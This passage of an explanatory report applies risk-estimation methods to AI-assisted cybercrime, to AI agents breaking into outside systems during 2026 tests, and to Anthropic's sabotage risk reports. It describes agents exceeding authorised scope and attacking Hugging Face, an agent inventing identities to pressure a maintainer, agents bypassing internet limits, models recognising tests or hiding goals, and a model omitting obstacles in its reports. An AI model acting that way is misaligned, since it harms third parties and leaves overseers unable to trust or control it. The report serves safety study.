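Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and that AI able to do all the benchmark tasks would raise it considerably further. At the 2025 level, the estimated risk rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs, because AI already helped with researching victims and writing convincing emails. For attacks on large power companies, the language model's estimates included little help from AI with the hardest technical work until AI could do the most difficult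 tasks. No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. The models also showed no clear shift by ransomware groups to larger companies.

In the two remaining scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The language model argued that unreliable AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But the team also noticed that it often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, and this can lower an average by itself. SaferAI calculates the average of a quantity with minimum a, most likely value m and maximum b as

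(a + 4m + b) / 6.

If damage ranges from $0.3 million to $1.5 million and is most likely to be $0.65 million, the average is $0.73 million. Narrowing the range to between $0.4 million and $0.9 million lowers the average to $0.65 million, even though the most likely value stays the same. If the ranges for all four factors narrowed in the same way, the estimated risk would fall by 38%. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

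### Missing routes, linked steps and changing attackers

Any such model leaves out some ways an attack could happen. Suppose attackers can enter a network by two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. If the modellers have missed a third independent route with a 20% chance, the true figure is 61%. Some Bayesian networks include an extra term for unknown routes, but SaferAI left it out for simplicity. The nine scenarios also cover only part of all cybercrime, and they count only financial losses, even for attacks on power companies that could kill people.

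Comparing the risk with and without AI removes some of this error, as it did in Righetti's model, but only if AI affects the missing routes about as much as the routes in the model. The comparison does not help with attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. SaferAI's models cover people who use AI in familiar kinds of attack, and so leave out AI agents that break into systems on their own, as some did in 2026.

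Steps can also depend on each other. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest complete each only 10% of the time. The average chance of completing either step is 50%, so multiplying the two averages gives a 25% success rate. The true rate is 41%, because attackers who complete the first step are mostly skilled. SaferAI reduces this problem by asking experts how likely each step is once the previous one has succeeded. In the example, that chance is 82% for the second step, and 50% × 82% gives the correct 41%. This works only if the experts consider just the attackers who are left at each step.

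The models do not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. In the hand-worked simulation, if the number of attempts is high whenever the second step is easy and low whenever it is hard, the only possible results are 7.5 and 67.5. The average rises from 30 to 37.5, and extreme results become more common. Ignoring such links tends to understate both the risk and the uncertainty.

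Unlike a broken pump, a criminal who meets a better defence may change methods. Some ransomware groups have stopped locking computers and now only steal data. Defenders adapt too, but SaferAI's models leave out any new defences they might adopt in response to AI, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. That may be true at first, but it is less convincing for forecasts about much more capable AI, because companies would have time to use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

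Another weak point is the link between test scores and real attacks. The model with the best BountyBench result found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. To fit this into a single scale, the team treated the model as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. The team also used Cybench scores as a proxy for the ability to negotiate a ransom, which Cybench's puzzles barely test. Several experts said they could not sensibly estimate that ability from the scores.

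These problems make a precise total misleading, much as the Lewis group found with WASH-1400. The ranges cover only the errors the experts thought they might have made, and leave out most of the error from missing routes or an unsuitable benchmark. Murray and colleagues accept this, calling the results illustrative and advising against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models can already help to compare risks and set priorities.

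### What explicit assumptions make possible

Defenders of the method reply, as with Righetti's model, that writing assumptions down lets others check and correct them. If a company reports only that its model gives attackers "limited" help, outsiders have little to check, but a police analyst can dispute a forecast that the number of ransomware groups will rise from 10 to 12. Researchers could also investigate the disagreement about whether new groups mainly lack skill or trust.

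Numerical predictions can also fail. Murray and colleagues say that modellers should review a model if it predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change. One of their ransomware models predicts that attacks per group will rise substantially once AI can do all the BountyBench tasks, enough for security firms to notice. They also hope to publish predictions before controlled experiments that compare people with and without AI help.

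Smaller effects will be harder to test this way. Recorded ransom payments fell by about 36% in 2024. Even if AI had raised payments by half that year, other changes could have lowered them enough to produce the same total. Likewise, a failed prediction could mean that AI helped attackers less than expected or that defences improved, so researchers need to record both how much AI helped and how defences changed.

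In January 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds for AI-assisted cyberattacks. A network can connect a model's abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws, to the harm they are likely to cause, and people can revise it as evidence arrives. A threshold could then refer to the harm itself, such as a 10% chance that AI adds more than $1 billion a year to fraud losses. Such a threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but it makes the deployment decision depend on every uncertain link between the model's test results and the losses.

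SaferAI compares a world with AI to one without it, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to compare it with a world that already has other models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Suppose existing models have already raised the number of successful attacks in the small example from 30 to 60 a year, and the new model would raise it to 67.5. Releasing it would then add 7.5 attacks a year, or $6 million at $0.8 million each. If safeguards stop four-fifths of attackers from using the new model, and those attackers keep using the old ones, the release adds only 1.5 attacks a year, so the safeguards are worth up to $4.8 million a year. SaferAI's published results assume that attackers get past all safeguards, but its networks could be used for this calculation with one more input, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards.

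## Revising the odds after the agent break-ins of 2026

SaferAI's models left out AI agents that break into systems on their own initiative. In July 2026 a large group of agents did this while OpenAI was testing them, and other developers and testers soon disclosed similar cases. These cases showed that such attacks were possible, but it was much less clear what probability to assign them.

### What happened in July

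An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs and browsing the web, with little supervision. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models got out of an isolated test of their hacking ability, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were running with reduced safeguards. The one mainly responsible was an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time.

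According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a security monitoring tool.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-ins with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, rather than the one or two previously thought to be involved. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. These counts may be incomplete, because METR's *Brief independent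 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) rests on six days of work by three people at OpenAI, and OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios describes further activity by the agents on 19 July.

Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's cases involved three organizations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and a malicious software package from its model Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. On 4 August, two testing organizations disclosed more cases, described in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

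### Before and after a first incident

Suppose someone is 90% confident that agents under test never attack outsiders, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they do so in one run in 1,000. That person would put the probability of an attack in the next run at one in 10,000. A single confirmed attack rules out the first hypothesis, so the estimate rises tenfold, to one in 1,000.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases where people have no such hypotheses to start from. It treats every rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first. The chance of n uses without an incident is (1 − p)^n, and averaging over all the possible rates gives the chance that the next use causes one:

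∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2).

After k break-ins in n runs, the estimated chance of a break-in on the next run is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A thousand runs without a break-in give an estimate of 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. (The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% from the same record.) If the next run leads to a break-in, the estimate roughly doubles, to 2/1,003.

Laplace's rule has an obvious weakness, which is that it puts the chance of an incident on the very first use at 50%. A more flexible version treats a person's starting belief as an imaginary record of a incidents in b uses:

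estimate = (k + a) / (n + b).

Laplace's rule is the case where a is 1 and b is 2. A first incident multiplies the estimate by about (a + 1)/a, so its effect depends heavily on a. Someone who thought agent break-ins were nearly impossible might have started with an a of 0.01, and should raise the estimate about a hundredfold after the first one. Another airbag crash would raise Waymo's estimated rate by only about 1%, because Waymo already has about 80 on record.

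After 1,000 clean runs, that person would have estimated the odds at 0.001% and a follower of Laplace at 0.1%, which is 100 times higher. After one break-in, their estimates would be 0.1% and 0.2%, only a factor of two apart. People who disagreed strongly about whether agents would attack outsiders should therefore disagree much less after July, if they accept the same count of runs and incidents.

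### Incidents with a shared cause

Dividing 700 attackers by 1,200 agents gives 58%, but this is a poor estimate of how often an agent under test will attack someone. The agents were working on the same kind of test and shared their discoveries, so one agent's success made the next attack more likely. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' behaviour, n agents provide about as much evidence as

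n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, the 1,200 agents are worth about 92 independent observations. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. The agents did not all behave alike, since the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Still, for estimating how often a test leads to a break-in, the whole event is close to a single observation. The figure of 700 is more useful for estimating how large a break-in can become once it starts.

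Incidents at different companies are better evidence because their agents did not share a message board, but the incidents still have causes in common. The companies train their models in similar ways, and many of the incidents came from hacking tests, where testers often switch off safeguards. Three such incidents are good evidence that hacking tests are dangerous, but weak evidence about the risk from agents that book flights.

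### Near misses and missing denominators

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the Hugging Face event as one incident with 12 reports, one of which concerns a customer of a second technology firm. Depending on the unit, the same event could count as one incident, two victims, 41 servers or 700 attackers, so a trend in the number of database entries may be a poor measure of the amount of harm.

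Reporting also changes over time. Suppose companies notice and disclose one in ten incidents, then search harder after a scandal and disclose half. Reports would rise fivefold even if the agents behaved as before. This may partly explain the disclosures that followed the Hugging Face attack. The database also does not record how many runs ended without trouble. Twenty incidents would mean a rate of one in 5,000 if companies had done 100,000 comparable runs, and one in 500,000 if they had done ten million.

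Near misses can help in estimating the odds of serious incidents because they are more common. OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier events. In May, agents found an unexpected way to communicate with one another, and in early July, agents caused an outage of an internal system. Nobody knows what share of such events leads to a serious break-in, but if it is about one in 100, ten of them in 1,000 runs would suggest a break-in rate of one in 10,000 before any break-in had happened.

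The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has thoroughly counted one kind of precursor, cheating in hacking exercises. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI examined sometimes broke the rules, from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. But cheating may be a poor predictor of attacks on outsiders. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than Mythos Preview, in 12.6% of runs, yet when AISI's agents later attacked real people, nearly all the attacks came from Mythos 5, a newer model in the same family as Mythos Preview, and very few came from Sol.

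METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on the forum version of METR's report criticized OpenAI's terms for the investigation and suggested laws requiring companies to admit investigators after severe incidents, with access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board. Such laws would also make reporting less dependent on each company's willingness to disclose.

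### Ten runs out of 122

For AISI's own incident, the total number of runs is known, so a rate can be calculated. In July the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in ten of those runs, or 8.2% (95% interval about 4.5% to 14.4%). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

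The average combines models that behaved very differently. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 recorded actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies the following rates.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% (11–35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5–14.5%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) |

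These intervals are too narrow because they treat the runs as independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. If this made the 122 runs only as informative as 30 independent ones, the interval for the overall rate would be about 2.6% to 23%.

The 8.2% also does not measure how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI acknowledges that it had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way, but OpenAI points out that the instructions identified the networks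 the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits.

To turn such a result into a deployment rate, one has to estimate several more quantities for each kind of task. If N is the number of tasks a year, r is how often an agent attempts an unsanctioned attack, s is the share of attempts that safeguards stop, and h is the share of the remaining attempts that cause harm, then

expected harmful attacks = N × r × (1 − s) × h.

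Suppose, with invented figures, that people give agents 100 million tasks a year and that 10,000 of these resemble AISI's challenge. At a rate of 8.2%, agents would attempt 820 attacks. If safeguards stop 95% of them and one in 20 of the rest causes harm, we should expect about two harmful attacks a year.

The other 99.99 million tasks may matter just as much. If agents attempt an attack in only one in 100,000 of them, that adds about 1,000 attempts, and AISI's test provides no evidence on whether that rate is right. AISI could improve the estimate for the first group by repeating the challenge with public safeguards on and correct instructions. Estimating the rate for the second group would require records of ordinary use or a realistic simulation of it.

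### Two tests that rank the models differently

In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach victims through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports attacks in 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's classifiers off.

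In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and checked whether they went beyond the authorized target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0%. The 0% means little without the number of runs. A forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, notes that Astra improved most on tests resembling that incident, and only two- or threefold in realistic work settings. We would expect this if OpenAI had corrected a particular failure more successfully than the general tendency behind it. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

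Astra may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Transformer reports that AISI cautioned that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, so it might hold back from attacking real systems. But AISI noted that other developers' models had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before taking harmful action in the real world. An agent that makes this mistake is dangerous even if it would never knowingly attack anyone.

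Tests can overstate a problem as well as understate it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how testers will grade them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated the problem. Models that did better on the tests still tended to do better in real use. Test scores may therefore help compare two models even when neither score is close to the deployment rate, but they are little help when two tests give opposite results about which model is safer.

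### Forecasting failures that tests rarely reveal

A better way to predict ordinary behaviour is to test models on ordinary requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent conversations with an old model, remove its last answer and have a new model write a replacement. They use the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model will answer badly after release.

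OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) checks these forecasts against what happened, using about 1.3 million conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across the models it studied, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were about ten times larger. The method was better at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common, and The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* puts its success rate at 92%. The models also had trouble distinguishing simulated conversations from real ones. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests.

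The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Agents are also harder to simulate than chatbots, because a simulated agent needs realistic responses from the programs and websites it uses. OpenAI has a second language model produce these responses, partly so that the agent cannot damage real systems. In more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Even if none of those tasks had led to a break-in, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000. At that rate, a company whose agents perform 100 million tasks a year could expect about 5,500 break-ins.

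*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate risks that a test can't show directly. The method estimates the probability, however small, that the model will give a harmful answer to each test question, then measures how the highest probabilities change as the number of questions grows. In a simplified example with invented figures, the most dangerous of 100 questions has a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, a million questions will include one with a 1% chance. A developer could therefore anticipate a problem before any test had produced a harmful answer.

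The forecast fails if the pattern changes beyond the tested range, or if future users ask different kinds of questions. Both are serious problems for agents, which can create new situations themselves. A test of 1,000 agents working separately would not have shown what they could do once they began exchanging messages. The method is more convincing for predicting a chatbot's wrong answers about medicines, where future questions resemble past ones.

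### What OpenAI's decisions rested on

OpenAI first restricted Astra because of what the model might be able to do. On 7 August, it said that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model would reach Critical, the highest cybersecurity threshold in its policy, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI applied it before releasing the model. The Hugging Face incident made such caution easier to justify because it had shown that a model could do damage before release.

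By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI based this decision on measured ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, found that Astra could exploit unknown flaws in widely used software but solved none of the hardest challenges. As with gpt-oss, such test results do not measure the probability of harm, which for Astra also depends on how often it would attack without instructions.

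OpenAI released Astra two days later, first to a limited set of organizations, and restricted its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It also began monitoring Astra for unauthorized actions whenever customers let it use tools. The monitoring addresses the kind of failure that occurred in July, while the classifiers and refusals deal mainly with malicious users.

Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got past limits on its internet access on 20 September. The company later resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A company can choose such a measure without a precise estimate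 of the odds, because it removes a step that most of the known attacks required. Waymo's withdrawal from motorways worked in the same way.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg quotes its explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about its work. OpenAI based the decision on the model's behaviour in tests. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they went without only the new version's improvements until its replacement arrived less than two months later. Because waiting gave up so little benefit, the break-even probability was low, and even a rough sign of trouble could justify the delay.

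The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts on a test of recently disclosed browser flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with stricter default limits, which also block some legitimate security research.

The evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour was less clear. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of intended behaviour, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it communicated poorly with users. Without comparable figures for GPT-6.1, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 had improved enough or OpenAI had accepted a weakness it had recently rejected. GPT-6.2 Astra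 also showed more signs of recognizing tests. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI is losing ground, because equal scores are less reassuring when tests become more misleading and models more capable.

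## Anthropic's reports on misalignment risk

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports on the risk that one of its own models quietly works against the company or its customers. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developers did not intend. The break-ins of 2026 left logs and victims that investigators could count, but a capable misaligned model might do nothing suspicious while people are watching, and the harm could go unnoticed for months. Because counting incidents is a poor way to estimate such a risk, the reports estimate it mainly by argument.

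The early reports covered sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. It might deliberately do poor safety research, hide a flaw in important code, corrupt the data that will train its successors, or copy itself to computers outside the developer's control. Most of the harm would come later, for example if a more powerful model escaped control because engineers had trusted falsified research.

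### Four ratings in ten months

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first assessment as practice for a company policy requirement that no model had yet triggered. Three more ratings followed.

| Published | Main models assessed | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
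| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Anthropic gave the April rating even though its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released. The model was also much more capable than earlier ones, better at working around restrictions, and used with less supervision. A model that attempts something harmful half as often is still more dangerous if each attempt is three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It thought these errors posed no significant risk with this model, but that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable ones.

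Axios reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August because of the recent cybersecurity incidents, and that the company did not plan to release Model 2. The August report appears to be the latest in the series.

The ratings don't all cover the same risks. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic assessed the risk of contributing to later catastrophes, and included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. For Mythos Preview, it assessed "significantly harmful outcomes", a broader category, but excluded honest mistakes. It also excluded harm through outside customers, because only a few had access. Some of the difference between two ratings could come from what each one covers.

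### How the argument fits together

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* bases its February argument about Opus 4.6 on four claims. The main concern is that a model could hide a dangerous goal while pursuing it consistently across many situations. The table lists each claim, what would make it wrong or uninformative, and whether METR, which reviewed the argument, agreed with the claim.

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | How it could fail | METR's view |
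|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce such goals | Larger scale, tampered data or an overlooked stage of training produces them | Mostly agreed |
| Alignment tests found no evidence of such goals | The tests did not include the situations in which they would appear | Agreed |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | It recognizes tests and behaves well only in them | Uncertain |
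| Limits on its abilities make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | It is more capable than staff realize, or a safeguard has a gap | Agreed |

The claim about training rests partly on experience with earlier models. Many people had used Opus 4.5, sometimes for important work, and nobody had reported clear signs that it had a dangerous goal. Anthropic accepts that this argument works only if the earlier model had similar training and was not much less capable. The company gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs. METR thought that even the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was too large for the argument to be strongly reassuring.

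Anthropic also looked for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It used Opus 4.5 to score the tasks for this danger from 0 to 100. The check failed to run on 4% of them, and none of the others scored above 18. In separate research, staff had tried to create misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to the normal training did not readily produce a consistent or well-hidden goal, but most of these experiments used weaker models.

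No single failure would overturn the conclusion, because the model would pose a serious risk in this way only if it had a dangerous goal, could hide it, and could act on it despite the safeguards. If training did produce such a goal, the tests should reveal it. If the model could hide the goal from the tests, the limits on its abilities and the safeguards should still stop it from doing much harm.

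These failures could happen together, which weakens the argument. A model capable enough to fool the tests is also more likely to get past the safeguards, so one unexpected jump in ability could defeat both. It would also make experience with earlier models less reassuring, since a lack of warning signs is weak evidence of safety if those models could hide them.

A model could also do damage without any lasting goal, by behaving dangerously in a narrow set of situations that testers never tried. Anthropic admits that its case against this risk is weaker and relies more on its safeguards. Anthropic (2025) had drawn a similar distinction in the full pilot report. Opus 4 still made mistakes in simple arithmetic and often went wrong on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, so it was poorly suited to carrying out a long secret plan, but these weaknesses were much less reassuring about a single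 harmful act.

By August, Anthropic had expanded the argument to eight claims, most with a verbal probability. It called severe misalignment that is both hidden and widespread "very unlikely", based on four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the details of the actual training, and the alignment tests. Anthropic presented each argument as showing only that such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

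Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone starts with a 50% chance of hidden misalignment, and that each of the four pieces of evidence is four times as likely to appear in a safe model as in a misaligned one. The odds fall from 1:1 to 1:256, a chance of about 0.4%. But if all four assume that models can't hide misalignment, together they may be worth little more than one piece of evidence, which would lower the chance only to 20%.

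It matters which of these is closer to the truth, because Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. The limitations Anthropic lists for its August argument include the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that these abilities could change suddenly with scale. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes another limitation, that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers think. All three bear on that shared assumption. The August report also includes Claude's own review of the argument, but the review provides little evidence here, since a model that was hiding something would have reason to approve the argument.

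### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR read the unredacted report on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it called several of the supporting claims weak.

One of their two main objections was that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in tests because it recognized them as tests. They also pointed out that the alignment tests had missed cheating and other minor misbehaviour, and so might have missed more. The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. It had relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees and had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

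An exchange between Anthropic and METR shows how hard evidence from safety tests is to interpret. Opus 4.6 did worryingly well on a test of whether it could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the test had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

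METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". The strength of this evidence depends on how likely a misaligned model would have been to cause a visible incident in that time. Suppose someone thought there was a 2% chance that Opus 4.6 had a dangerous goal. If such a model had a 50% chance of causing an incident in those weeks, seeing none lowers the estimate to about 1%. If it was waiting to act and had only a 5% chance of causing one, the estimate falls only to 1.9%.

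People may also fail to notice incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained access to a real outside system during a faulty test in January 2026. The company found this only in August, because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the relevant set. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The January incident happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use. But METR and Anthropic both assessed Opus 4.6 in early 2026 without knowing about the incident, which was relevant to their assessments.

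Another drawback of evidence from public use is that a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model. The evidence can only help with later decisions, such as whether to keep the model available or release a similar one.

METR was more critical of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research and development. This part covers the risk that AI could do research by itself and speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power between countries or quickly lead to more dangerous AI. Anthropic rated the risk very low, largely because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate such research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's survey of its staff was small, with coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly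 accelerate research before it could automate all of it.

On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It accepted the rating because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate a major field of research, as did the lack of any public report that it had done so. A revised version of METR's assessment, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found the conclusion inadequately supported. Even if the conclusion is correct, relying on the same poor argument would offer little protection when the next model is more capable.

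In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But the review considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

How far outsiders can rely on these reviews depends partly on their terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the August misalignment argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, called their review relatively lightweight, and disclosed that the company could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sums up METR's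 position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. A right of veto is a good reason to discount praise, because the public might never see a damning review, but it is a weaker reason to discount criticism that the company allowed METR to publish.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

By Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for flawed arguments, the chance of a mistake limits how low a risk Anthropic's reports can establish. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1%. The total is

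0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the figure in the argument. Additional evidence that lowers that figure to one in a billion would hardly change the total. Halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it. Once an argument already implies a very small risk, it is therefore more useful to have critics look for mistakes in it than to refine the estimate.

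1% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a given argument in Anthropic's reports is flawed. The February 2026 Risk Report rated four kinds of risk. The rating for known biological and chemical weapons assumed that classifiers were protecting the models, but the classifiers had been off for thousands of contractors. METR found the argument on automated research inadequate. Four arguments are far too few to give a reliable rate, but serious problems in two of them suggest a chance in the tens of percent.

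A flaw in the argument does not mean that the catastrophe is likely. In both of these cases Anthropic still thought the risk low after learning of the problem or the criticism, and METR accepted Anthropic's rating for automated research. If an argument fails, the estimate goes back to roughly what it would have been without it. Under the formula, someone who would otherwise put the risk at 1%, and who thinks the argument has a one in four chance of being flawed, can't reasonably go below 0.25%, however strong the argument would be if sound.

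Combining independent arguments is one way around this limit. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and either is enough to show that the risk is tiny, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Anthropic aims for something similar by combining evidence about a model's goals with safeguards that should work even if that evidence is wrong. Much of this benefit would be lost if a single hidden ability could defeat both.

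### Words instead of numbers

Anthropic did not give a probability for any of its four overall ratings. In the pilot report, it explained that staff did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. This is a reasonable objection to a single figure, because a number such as 0.03% would suggest a precision that nobody has, and journalists might repeat it without the caveats.

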